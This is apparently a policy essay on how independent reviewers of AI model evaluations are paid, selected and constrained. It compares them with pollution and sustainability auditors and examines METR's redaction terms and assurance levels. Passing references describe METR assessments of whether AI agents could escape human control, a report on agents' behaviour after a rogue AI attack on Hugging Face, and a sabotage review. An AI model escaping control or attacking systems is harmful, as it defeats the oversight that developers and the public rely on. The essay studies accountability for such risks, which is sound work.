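Gujarat's auditors were qualified, periodically recertified and subject to compulsory rotation, yet they still misreported on a huge scale. Licensing AI reviewers on competence alone would not solve this problem. The trial also makes it harder to rely on reviewers' good character. METR and SecureBio may be far more scrupulous than Gujarat's auditors, but the firms in the trial changed their behaviour when their incentives changed, and there is no reason to think AI experts would not do the same.

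An adapted version of the reform would probably have a smaller effect in AI than it had in Gujarat, although J-PAL thinks it reasonable to assume similar results in other audit markets. Many of Gujarat's auditors charged less than the cost of doing the work. AI evaluators show no sign of anything so crude, so there is probably less dishonesty to remove.

AI reviews are also harder to check. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument a few days later and see whether the first team had told the truth. A second reviewer could check parts of an AI review in a similar way, by regrading the biology transcripts or rerunning the tasks and comparing the scores. But there is no true reading to compare with a reviewer's opinion that the developer tried hard enough at elicitation, so a bonus for accuracy would be very hard to calculate.

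Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. In the year before the trial, it had temporarily disconnected the water or electricity of almost 10% of them, so an honest audit put the worst polluters at real risk of punishment. A developer whose model scores 55% against its own threshold of 50% usually faces no comparable penalty. Without one, finding violations may not be enough to change behavior. In another part of the trial, Duflo and colleagues arranged for government inspectors to visit some plants about four times a year instead of twice. In their preliminary analysis, the inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still remained between an inspection and punishment.

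The trial tested random assignment, pooled pay and rechecks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. This is a problem because the field may be able to afford only some of them.

### Who should pay the reviewer?

A pooled fund would be the simplest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10–50 million per company. The fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. The Decoder reports that AVERI is trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff, so one company's contribution could support a team of about that size.

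Each way of paying creates a different kind of dependence:

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, at market rates | Reviewers can hire experienced staff and grow | A harsh report may cost them the next contract |
| The developer, costs only | Little profit at stake | The developer can still stop hiring them |
| Donors | No income from the company under review | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may own AI shares |
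| A fund to which all developers contribute | No single developer controls a reviewer's income | Whoever runs the fund can favour or exclude reviewers |

A pooled fund seems the best of these options. If the scheme were voluntary, a developer that disliked a report could stop contributing, but it would be withdrawing money from every reviewer at once and could not easily present this as a routine choice of supplier. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the first money, which is convenient, but critics would have an obvious complaint. METR would have to decide whether its present policy allows it to accept pooled industry money.

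A fund would not by itself guarantee reviewers access. If the developer can still turn away the reviewer the fund chose, it keeps the more important part of its power over the review.

### Random assignment with very few experts

Gujarat had more willing auditors than the trial needed in both years, and an audit visit took about a day. AI evaluation has a handful of specialist teams, and a review may take months. If five teams in the world could review the biology test properly, but two were busy and a third had a financial tie to the developer, the lottery would have only two teams to choose from. It would still prevent the developer from choosing the more lenient team, but it might pick the less capable one, or one that needs weeks to learn systems the other knows well.

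Random rechecks need fewer people. The fund could let a developer and a reviewer continue to work together, then pick one in five finished reviews at random for a recheck. A second team would regrade a sample of the transcripts and read the file for obvious omissions. The first reviewer would not know in advance which reviews the fund would pick, so it would have a reason to do them all carefully. Ten major reviews a year would mean two rechecks. The Gujarat trial doesn't prove that rechecks work without the other changes, but they are the part that a small field can most easily staff. The second team would need access to the same secrets.

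### Cooling-off periods

"Cooling-off period" has two meanings, each with different drawbacks. In accounting, it usually means a break from a long-standing client. IESBA's *The Restructured Code* refers to a required break of five consecutive years for the partner in charge of an audit. Koivula and Tlaie want similar rotation for AI assessors who work with a single company. Rotation is meant to limit familiarity, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest. Every rotation also loses knowledge of how a developer's systems work. Rotating individuals would lose less of it than rotating whole organisations, because colleagues could pass on what they knew, but this requires a team with people to spare.

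The other meaning is a required gap between working for a developer and reviewing it, in either order. A badly drawn rule would exclude many reviewers. If 40 experts could review the biology test, and half of them had left one of four large developers in the past five years, in equal numbers, a rule against recent experience at any developer would exclude 20 of them from every review. Barring people only from reviewing their own former employer would exclude five from a review of any one of those developers. This narrower rule would still deal with most of the problem, provided that anyone who still holds a developer's shares also stays off reviews of that developer and its close rivals.

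A long ban on joining the developer after a review might deter many of the best reviewers, who are young engineers with developers as their main alternative employers. A sensible starting point would be a one-year ban for reviewers who sign an attestation and no ban for junior staff.

### How much independence is enough

How independent a reviewer must be depends on how others will use the review. Someone with close ties to OpenAI could have given it good advice on the gpt-oss tests, and the company could have judged the suggestions for itself. But people who rely on a public attestation are trusting the reviewer's judgment about evidence they will never see, so a tie that would be harmless in an adviser can make the attestation worthless.

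Any reviewer who provides an attestation should meet a few conditions that are easy to satisfy: no pay contingent on results, no shares in the developer, no discussions about a job with the developer during the review, and a public list of funders and past employers. Payment through a pool and occasional rechecks would come next. Requiring strict separation from the industry would, for now, exclude too many people with the expertise to catch errors such as miscounted refusals.

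A reviewer's access needs separate protection. A contract could guarantee access until after the attestation is published. The developer would still be free to choose another reviewer for the next model, but the contract could require it to give public reasons for not inviting the same one back, or for ending the work early.

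## What may reviewers publish, and who controls the text?

A reviewer with guaranteed access may still have no right to publish what it finds. Suppose the reviewer of the 200-task biology test discovers the 400 miscounted refusals, which put the model's real pass rate at 51%, just over the danger threshold. Whether the public hears about this depends on the contract. A developer with a right to approve the review can withhold its approval. If it can redact anything non-public, it can delete the number of refusals, since nobody outside the company knew it. If it can redact only what would help someone make a pathogen, it can't delete that number.

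METR has worked under several sets of terms and generally describes them in its reports. The table lists five of them, roughly from tightest to loosest. All five are looser than the terms of METR's early pilot work on GPT-4 and Claude. Barnes explained that METR had no right to disclose its findings under those earlier terms.

| Work | What the developer could do to METR's text | What METR told readers about it |
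|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss reports for OpenAI, 2025 | Approve it or refuse to | That OpenAI had approved the text, and the subject of one material edit |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | The terms, and whether the text left any important redaction undescribed |
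| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May 2026 | Redact or anonymise non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
| Two reports on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

The terms for publishing have not become steadily less restrictive. Anthropic still held a veto in October 2026, five months after METR published the Frontier Risk Report without needing any company's approval.

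### When the developer approves the text

The nondisclosure agreement for the gpt-oss review required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR's GPT-5 report went through a similar process. METR says its conclusions did not change as a result in either case.

Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had cut from the GPT-5 report: details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before publication. Most of this sounds harmless, and Sato repeated that the cuts did not affect the conclusions.

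METR made one material edit to the gpt-oss post. The discussion of OpenAI's response to METR's request for clear risk thresholds originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR did so and described the edit in a footnote.

The edit was short, but it concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI dropped more precise criteria from the draft or made only trivial changes. OpenAI's reason was about a type of document, and METR's footnote mentions no harm that this comparison would have caused. Companies have a fair case for keeping drafts private, since people write more candidly when they expect to revise. But under a rule like this, a developer can keep any awkward sentence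 out of a review as long as it appeared only in a draft.

Anthropic's veto in October 2026 had even less visible effect. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during publication review. They made small wording changes and some improvements to method in response to the company's feedback. They expect different terms in future.

In the published cases, developers made little use of their powers. This is limited evidence of restraint, because any review a developer blocked would be missing from those cases. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften the text before the developer reads it.

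### Four questions about Anthropic's redactions

With the sabotage report of summer 2025, the cuts at issue were in Anthropic's own text. METR assessed them on four criteria that Anthropic had put to it:

- **Scope.** How much had Anthropic removed, and of what kind? METR found the cuts relatively small. They covered how the company filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the status of internal research. The public version marked every cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so that readers would know the rest of the text was intact.
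- **Justification.** Did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public? It did. The reasons were misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR thought the details would plausibly help competitors.
- **Balance.** Had Anthropic weighed its own interests fairly against society's interest in transparency? METR thought so, and judged that disclosing any of the material would have brought little benefit or even done harm.
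- **Materiality.** Did any redaction bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

The last criterion is oddly narrow, because redacted evidence can matter just as much when it is the reason a reviewer agrees. METR answered the broader question anyway when it singled out the effective-compute estimates and the details of Opus 4.1, which it had advised Anthropic to summarise for the public. The final report did so only in part. It disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but didn't give the figure.

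This procedure works well for checking redactions, but a developer can also keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a later Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, which contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. The report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal research evaluations and its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its work. METR also had answers to more than two dozen of its own questions. A statement that Anthropic had redacted nothing would have been true but misleading. It is more useful for a reviewer to ask whether its conclusions depend on anything the public can't see, even if that material was never in a draft.

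### The Frontier Risk Report

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whether AI agents used inside the four participating companies could escape human control. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

No company had the right to approve that report. METR sent all four a draft as notice one week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The exercise covered a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, rather than a particular model awaiting release, which makes it harder for a company to use a product launch as a reason to rush or postpone publication.

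METR calls the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements. It also says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and two of the terms show why.

Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. But if a report describes a serious lapse at one of four unnamed companies, the three that did nothing wrong also come under suspicion, and the one responsible has less reason to improve.

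Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the release of any of their non-public information. Since the private reports came first, a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then left. The public report names four participants, and readers cannot tell whether any others took part and withdrew.

Letting companies exit silently was defensible in a pilot, because some might not have joined otherwise, and METR would then have learned much less about them. It would be a serious flaw in a permanent arrangement, because the company with the worst private report has the strongest reason to leave. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

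### Redaction statements

METR now puts a redaction statement at the top of its reports, giving its public judgment on whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. In a typical statement, from the Frontier Risk Report, METR says that apart from redactions the text mentions explicitly, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The statement depends on how well the text describes the gaps. If a developer removes important evidence, METR tries to agree with the developer on a description of what is missing. If they agree, the description goes into the text and the statement needs no further warning. Otherwise, METR qualifies the statement to tell readers that important material is missing and that the report does not describe it.

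Reviewers may not mention less important cuts. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR left out several interesting details that supported its main claims, without qualifying the statement or marking where it cut them. It acknowledges that deciding which redactions were relevant enough to note was subjective. METR also judged relevance by whether the material mattered to its own conclusions, but a customer who wants to know which company monitors its agents best may care about evidence that METR did not need.

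METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* refers to a set of principles for work with AI companies when the public might rely on that work to understand risks. METR published its approach to transparency on 14 October 2026 and applied it in two reports on Anthropic the following month. Under these terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

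In its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report, METR says only that the text describes every redaction important to its conclusions. In the accompanying assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

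Both statements can be accurate, because a report can describe evidence without giving readers enough to judge it. From "We saw internal data on research speed", readers learn what kind of evidence was used, but they can't judge how well it supports the argument. The longer statement is far more useful, and a reader who saw only the shorter one could easily miss how much of the case was confidential.

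Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, which is reasonable to protect on both safety and commercial grounds. But the assessment was about what accelerates AI research, so the best evidence was bound to be what Anthropic most wanted to withhold. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its evaluators would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, while warning that details of compute and training were sensitive. On this subject, the public got the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

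### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation after the Hugging Face break-in had similar redaction terms but a more contentious scope. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the work of two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July but invited the team back twice in August, first to clear up questions about the datasets and run more experiments, then to work on a fuller set of transcripts after the team pointed out gaps.

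OpenAI set seven questions and limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The team concentrated on the final week. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process and its planned fixes.

METR had publicly asked for much more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, search the training data for causes and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR accepted that such an investigation could take months and that a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI commissioned at most the narrower investigation.

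OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could outline the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, it allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' written reasoning, while the team's private report had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the model's own.

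OpenAI also gave feedback unrelated to confidentiality, and the team made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Factual corrections are welcome in any report, but emphasis and tone contain no secrets and largely determine how alarmed a reader will be. METR discloses that its awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its substantive claims.

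The report's title calls the investigation independent, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also describes METR and Redwood as independent. Some readers strongly disagreed, objecting that OpenAI had chosen the questions and could edit the answers, that the team could not query the model most involved, and that OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. The team was also contrasted with American air crash investigators, who don't need an airline's permission to publish.

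OpenAI decided what METR's team would examine and had a large say in what the team could print, and an accurate title would have made that clear. METR argues that it took no fee (though it used about $400,000 of free model access), that OpenAI supplied more data each time the team found a gap, and that the report discloses the terms. Critics knew what to object to largely because of that disclosure. These are fair points, but they support calling the investigators independent rather than the investigation itself.

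OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the team's 91-page report. OpenAI's report drew on the team's work, but the team had not seen it before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the team's scope. A reader who sees both could easily assume that METR had checked OpenAI's report.

### What silence is worth

A redaction statement doesn't help readers if the report is never published. How much that matters depends on whether they know that a review took place.

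Suppose 70% of withheld evaluations are sound, and a reviewer approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the error rates of AI reviewers. Of 1,000 evaluations, the reviewer approves 630 of the 700 sound ones and 90 of the 300 unsound ones. So 630 of the 720 approvals are correct, and an approval raises a reader's confidence that an evaluation is sound from 70% to 87.5%.

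The other 280 evaluations consist of 70 sound ones and 210 unsound ones. If developers publish only approvals, the public sees no result for any of these 280. A reader who knew a review was under way and sees no result should lower their confidence that the evaluation is sound to 70 in 280, or 25%, while a reader who never heard of the review stays at 70%. A developer with a bad evaluation can therefore keep public confidence 45 percentage points higher by hiding the review.

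Secrecy also harms developers who did nothing wrong. If readers came to believe that half of all evaluations had undergone a secret review, their confidence in any evaluation without a published review would fall to about 60%, even if no outsider had ever looked at it.

An announced review can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a reviewer falling ill or running out of time. If one review in ten failed this way regardless of the evaluation's quality, silence would imply a 38% chance that the evaluation was sound. That is still bad news for the developer, but the possibility of an innocent failure is a reason to let the reviewer explain what happened.

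A developer can also try several reviewers and publish only an approval. Suppose it can try up to three, whose mistakes are independent of one another. Almost every sound evaluation gets an approval, since all three reviewers reject it only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But all three reject an unsound one only 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so 65.7% of unsound evaluations now get an approval too. Of 1,000 evaluations, about 699 sound and 197 unsound ones end up with an approval. An evaluation with a published approval then has a 78% chance of being sound, not much better than the 70% that the reader started with.

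Disclosing the earlier rejections changes the picture completely:

| What the reader knows | Chance that the evaluation is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any review | 70% |
| The only reviewer approved it | 87.5% |
| One approved it, and any earlier rejections are secret | 78% |
| One approved it after one rejected it | 50% |
| One approved it after two rejected it | 12.5% |
| An announced review produced no statement | 25% |

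Assuming that reviewers make independent mistakes overstates how well shopping would work. Reviewers with similar training who read the same file from the same developer will often miss the same fault. If all three would always reach the same verdict, the developer would gain nothing by trying more of them, and the figure for an approval would still be 87.5%. The true figure is probably between the two. Serial shopping would also be difficult at present because there are so few qualified teams, although a law requiring reviews would create more.

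A developer that has the right to approve a review before publication can use a milder form of opinion shopping with a single reviewer, by holding back the review until it likes the wording.

No published case shows a developer shopping in this way, but published reports can't rule it out. METR lists 15 evaluation reports going back to its work on GPT-4 and Claude, 12 of them in partnership with developers, but the list wouldn't show any engagements that ended without a report. The other three reports, all on DeepSeek or Qwen models, involved no company. Anyone can download those models, so METR didn't need permission to test them or to publish.

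### What the contract should contain

Several terms follow from this, and most of them cost little:

- **Announce the review before it starts.** The notice should name the reviewer, the evaluation, the questions and the expected date. OpenAI did part of this in July 2026, when it said publicly that METR would assess the Hugging Face incident. Had no report followed, people would have asked why.
- **Allow exit, but not silent exit.** A developer may need to end a review early. The reviewer should be free to disclose that it ended, at whose request, and whether the work had reached any findings.
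- **List every reviewer.** An attestation should name all those whom the developer has engaged on the same evaluation, including any who did not approve it.
- **Limit redaction to defined categories.** Instructions for misuse, security details, personal data and specific trade secrets would cover nearly every legitimate case. The reviewer should mark each cut where it occurs and give its category. "Non-public" is too broad, because almost everything a reviewer finds is non-public.
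- **Protect the conclusion.** The developer should have no power to remove the verdict or a statement that the verdict depends on redacted evidence.
- **Set a deadline for comments.** The developer could have ten working days to point out errors and secrets, after which the reviewer may publish. If the developer also comments on tone, the reviewer can ignore it.

In the biology test, the developer could then remove the tasks, the answers and any prompts that got past its safeguards, but not the 400 refusals or the corrected pass rate of 51%.

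Trade secrets would remain the hardest category. Much of what Anthropic cut in November would probably qualify, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals. Even under a narrower contract, then, not much more of the evidence might have been released. Someone other than the developer should at least decide disputed cases. Reviewers could also put the full text in a confidential annex, as reviewers of voting machines have done, and send it to a government institute. METR's existing right to tell readers how much its findings depend on redacted evidence matters most in such cases. Without it, the November assessment would have looked much better supported in public than it was.

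## What is the difference between limited and reasonable assurance?

A contract can stop a developer from deleting a reviewer's conclusion, but the reviewer still has to decide how strong a conclusion its evidence supports. Accountants have rules for this. Their main international standard for checking anything other than past financial accounts is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which offers two levels. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer does enough work to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely, then affirms the claim. For limited assurance, it does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether it came across anything that suggests a material error. (The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are a different scale, for audits of AI companies.)

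### Who makes the claim, and what the reviewer measures it against

Every assurance engagement has at least three parties: one responsible for the thing being examined, one that examines it, and the intended users. In the 200-task biology test, the developer is responsible for the model, the reviewer examines the result, and the users are everyone who relies on that result to judge the model. Because the developer also did the measuring, this is an attestation engagement. If the reviewer had run its own test and published its own score, it would be a direct engagement under the standard.

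The reviewer vouches for a piece of information, here the published pass rate of 41%, and not for the model itself. The criteria are the benchmarks used to turn the model's behaviour into a score, including what counts as a pass and how to treat a refusal. Under the standard, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different reviewers apply them in similar circumstances. Complete criteria produce information that omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect users' decisions.

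The criteria must also be available to the intended users, which is difficult when the method is secret. A developer could publish the scoring rules and withhold only the tasks and answers. It could also limit the attestation to users who may see the criteria, such as a government institute, and include a warning for everyone else. But a reviewer who publicly vouched for a score calculated by secret rules would not meet the standard.

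An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions. This test is the same for both limited and reasonable assurance, because it depends on what users need and not on how hard the reviewer worked. A reviewer giving limited assurance is more likely to miss a material error, but does not tolerate larger errors. With a danger threshold of 50%, a three-point error that turned a true 44% into 41% might well be immaterial, while one that turned 51% into 48% would matter a great deal. Several small errors can also be material together.

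### The evidence and the wording

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Mostly questions to staff and checks that the figures look plausible, with fewer items examined | More items examined, plus tests of the developer's own controls where the reviewer relies on them |
| How the developer produced the figure | The reviewer considers the process | The reviewer evaluates the controls over the process and confirms, by more than asking staff, that they exist |
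| If something looks wrong | Extra work until the reviewer knows whether the error is material | A new assessment of the risks and a revised plan |
| Conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the 41% pass rate is materially misstated." | "In our opinion, the 41% pass rate is fairly stated in all material respects." |

The negative conclusion in a limited assurance report depends on how thoroughly the reviewer looked as well as on the developer's result, so a reviewer who hardly looked could write it truthfully. The standard therefore requires the report to summarize the work done, ordinarily in more detail than for reasonable assurance, and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

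Readers need that summary because limited assurance covers a wide range. At the low end, the review increases readers' confidence by only a little more than an inconsequential amount, and at the high end it falls just short of reasonable assurance. One limited review of the biology test might consist of a few interviews, and another of several weeks' regrading. The IAASB thinks reviewers ordinarily can't put a number on the level of assurance they reach. Even reasonable assurance isn't certainty, since it also rests on samples and judgment.

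A reviewer who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. This rule would be especially useful in AI. If a developer agreed to a reasonable assurance review and then refused to hand over the transcripts, the reviewer could not issue a limited assurance statement instead.

### When the conclusion is not clean

A reviewer who finds a material error, or who lacks evidence that could be material, has to modify the conclusion. There are three ways to do so:

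- **Qualified.** The reviewer accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem. Suppose a model report covers four biology tests, and the developer miscounted refusals in one of them. The reviewer can affirm the rest.
- **Adverse.** The error is both material and pervasive, meaning that it affects much of what the developer reported. If the 41% is the only result and the correct figure is 51%, the reviewer states that the result is wrong.
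- **Disclaimer.** The reviewer gives no conclusion because the missing evidence could hide a material and pervasive error. This would be right if the developer had deleted all 2,000 transcripts. Losing the transcripts of one test in four would probably lead only to a qualification.

The reviewer may also be able to withdraw. Unlike a disclaimer, a withdrawal may leave no public record if the contract lets the reviewer leave without announcing it.

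An adverse conclusion is worded as directly in limited assurance as in reasonable assurance. If a reviewer hired for limited assurance notices a possible material error, it must investigate until it can determine whether there is one. If the error is pervasive, the reviewer says so plainly in the report. Limited assurance can therefore provide strong evidence that a result is wrong, even though a favorable conclusion is only weak evidence that the result is right.

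In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the reviewer carries out steps agreed with the client, and sometimes with other parties, and reports what it found, such as "We regraded 30 randomly chosen transcripts, and our grade matched the original in all 30." The reviewer gives no conclusion, so readers must decide what the findings imply. This is an honest format for a narrow check, and it avoids arguments about whether the evidence justifies an opinion. But the reviewer is not responsible for deciding whether the steps were sufficient. A developer could choose 20 procedures that its evaluation was sure to pass, and readers might mistake the 20 clean findings for approval.

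### Thirty transcripts or three hundred

In the regrading example, how much the reviewer can conclude depends on how many transcripts they regrade. Suppose the reviewer regrades 30 of the 2,000 transcripts, chosen at random, and agrees with the original grade every time. If a share *p* of all the grades are wrong, the chance that 30 random draws miss every wrong one is about (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 9.5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9.5% of the grades are wrong.

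In the worst case, all the wrong grades are passes that the grader marked as failures. Adding these 190 hidden passes to the 820 that the developer counted gives a true pass rate of 50.5%, just above the threshold. If the reviewer regrades 300 transcripts and finds no error, the limit on wrong grades falls to about 1%, or 20 hidden passes, and the true pass rate is at most about 42%.

The reviewer can do better by sampling only the 1,180 transcripts that the grader failed, because only those can contain hidden passes:

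| Transcripts regraded, all without error | Drawn from | Highest pass rate the reviewer cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | All 2,000 | 50.5% |
| 300 | All 2,000 | 42.0% |
| 30 | The 1,180 failures | 46.6% |
| 300 | The 1,180 failures | 41.6% |

So 30 transcripts can be enough if the reviewer picks them well. Even with a sample from all 2,000, two more clean transcripts would have brought the limit just below 50%. The number needed depends on how close the score is to the threshold. If the developer had reported 48%, the reviewer would have needed about 150 clean transcripts from the full set.

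If just one of the 30 grades from the full set is wrong, the limit on wrong grades rises to about 15% and the highest possible pass rate to 56%. Under the standard, a reviewer giving limited assurance would then have to regrade more.

These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong grade. If it notices only half of them, the limits double, and 30 clean transcripts from the full set are compatible with a true pass rate of 60%. With 300 clean transcripts, that rate falls to 43%. The figures also assume that the reviewer draws the transcripts one by one. Reading all ten attempts at three tasks would yield 30 transcripts but cover only three tasks, and one badly written rubric can spoil all ten grades for a task.

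Neither sample size defines a level of assurance. Regrading 30 transcripts would fit within a limited review. Regrading 300 could support reasonable assurance about the grading, but the reviewer would also want to know, for example, who could edit the transcripts and whether the developer had dropped any failed runs before calculating the score.

Even if a reviewer finds no errors in 300 transcripts, a lot remains untested. For example, a reviewer who applied the developer's rule that refusals are failures would agree with the grade on every refusal in the sample, and so wouldn't notice that refusals were miscounted.

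Elicitation is a bigger gap. If a better prompt would have turned 180 of the 1,180 failures into passes, the model can reach the threshold, but regrading all 2,000 transcripts would not reveal this because those failures were graded correctly. The reviewer would have to try other prompts, and even if none of them worked, someone more skilled might find one that did.

### Do readers notice the difference?

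The two levels are useful only if readers understand them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments on sustainability reports, which describe things like a company's emissions and water use.

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed a fictional electronics company's water-use report to 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Each participant read either a limited or a reasonable assurance report, then rated their confidence in the company's information on an 11-point scale.

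| Average confidence | Limited | Reasonable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The students could tell the levels apart, but the level changed their confidence only about half as much as it changed the auditors'. The two groups roughly agreed about reasonable assurance, but the students trusted limited assurance more. The gap is modest, and so is the statistical evidence that it depends on the level (one-tailed p = 0.042). Auditors may also be too sceptical, so their answers don't necessarily show how much confidence each level deserves.

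Ordinary readers probably do worse than these students, because nobody checks whether they understand a report's assurance level. Bhaskar and colleagues made participants answer questions about the level before they could continue, and anyone who got one wrong received feedback and tried again.

*Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) reports an Egyptian experiment that gives some idea of what happens without this correction. The researchers explained the levels to 87 business students and then showed them assurance reports. They excluded 39 students (45%) who could not correctly identify the level they had seen. For anyone writing to the public, these exclusions matter more than how the other 48 students reacted. Those students responded more favourably to reasonable assurance, and even preferred it from a non-audit firm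 to limited assurance from an audit firm. However, everyone saw the limited version first, so some may have been responding to an obvious upgrade.

By contrast, *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* found in an experiment that non-professional investors judged an investment more favourably with limited than with reasonable assurance when the sustainability assurance report stood alone. The level made no difference when that report was combined with the assurance report on the financial accounts. Several earlier experiments that Bhaskar and colleagues review found higher confidence with reasonable assurance, so this result looks like an outlier, but it is another reason not to rely on readers to interpret the wording correctly.

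None of these experiments used an AI evaluation, and many people who read about a model's safety will know less about assurance than a business student. A reviewer of the biology test could help them by stating the limit in the conclusion: "We regraded 30 transcripts and found no errors, but we cannot rule out a true pass rate slightly above the danger threshold." Almost anyone can understand that sentence, and it is much harder to mistake for approval.

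### Why regulators start with limited assurance

The IAASB has written a standard for assurance of sustainability reporting, ISSA 5000, which replaces ISAE 3000 in this field and covers both limited and reasonable assurance. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) equates reasonable assurance with the level of a financial audit and limited assurance with that of a less thorough review of accounts.

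Companies that have a choice mostly buy limited assurance, which is cheaper. According to figures that Bhaskar and colleagues cite, 66% of the S&P 500 companies that published sustainability reports for 2023 had at least part of them assured. But in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, fewer than one in ten reporting companies chose reasonable assurance.

Several governments have planned to begin with limited assurance and tighten the requirement later. California's law provides for limited assurance in 2026, and reasonable assurance from 2030, of companies' direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. Brazil also planned to move from limited to reasonable assurance in 2026. Australia is phasing in both levels for climate reports, according to AUASB (2025), the country's auditing standards board. The gradual approach gives companies time to build systems for data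 they may never have collected carefully, and assurance firms time to train staff.

The European Union originally left open a similar move to reasonable assurance but has since abandoned it. Mondaq's *The omnibus saga comes to an end for now* explains that it removed the requirement for reasonable assurance standards to spare companies extra cost and complexity. The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on its limited assurance standards. The Commission has until July 2027 to adopt them.

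A law on AI reviews could easily go the same way. Limited assurance would be a sensible start because there are few qualified reviewers, but the companies paying for it would have a strong incentive to argue that it was enough. If the law set a date for the stricter level at the outset, as California did, they would at least have to make that argument in public.

### Does AI evaluation have settled criteria?

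The analogy with sustainability is limited because AI evaluation has no equivalent to the standards European companies use for sustainability reporting. An official advisory group wrote those standards under the Commission's oversight. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025) treats them as suitable criteria because a recognised organisation developed them through a transparent process. The EU therefore already had criteria when it chose limited assurance, which it did for reasons of cost. In AI evaluation, the STREAM criteria cover only reporting, and the NAAIMES guide leaves out how to interpret results.

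Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so AI reviewers cannot get around a lack of suitable criteria by giving limited assurance until the field matures. A reviewer giving limited assurance can do less work and give a weaker conclusion, but it still needs to know what it is measuring against. For example, "We found no sign that the developer's elicitation was inadequate" has little meaning if nobody has said what adequate elicitation is.

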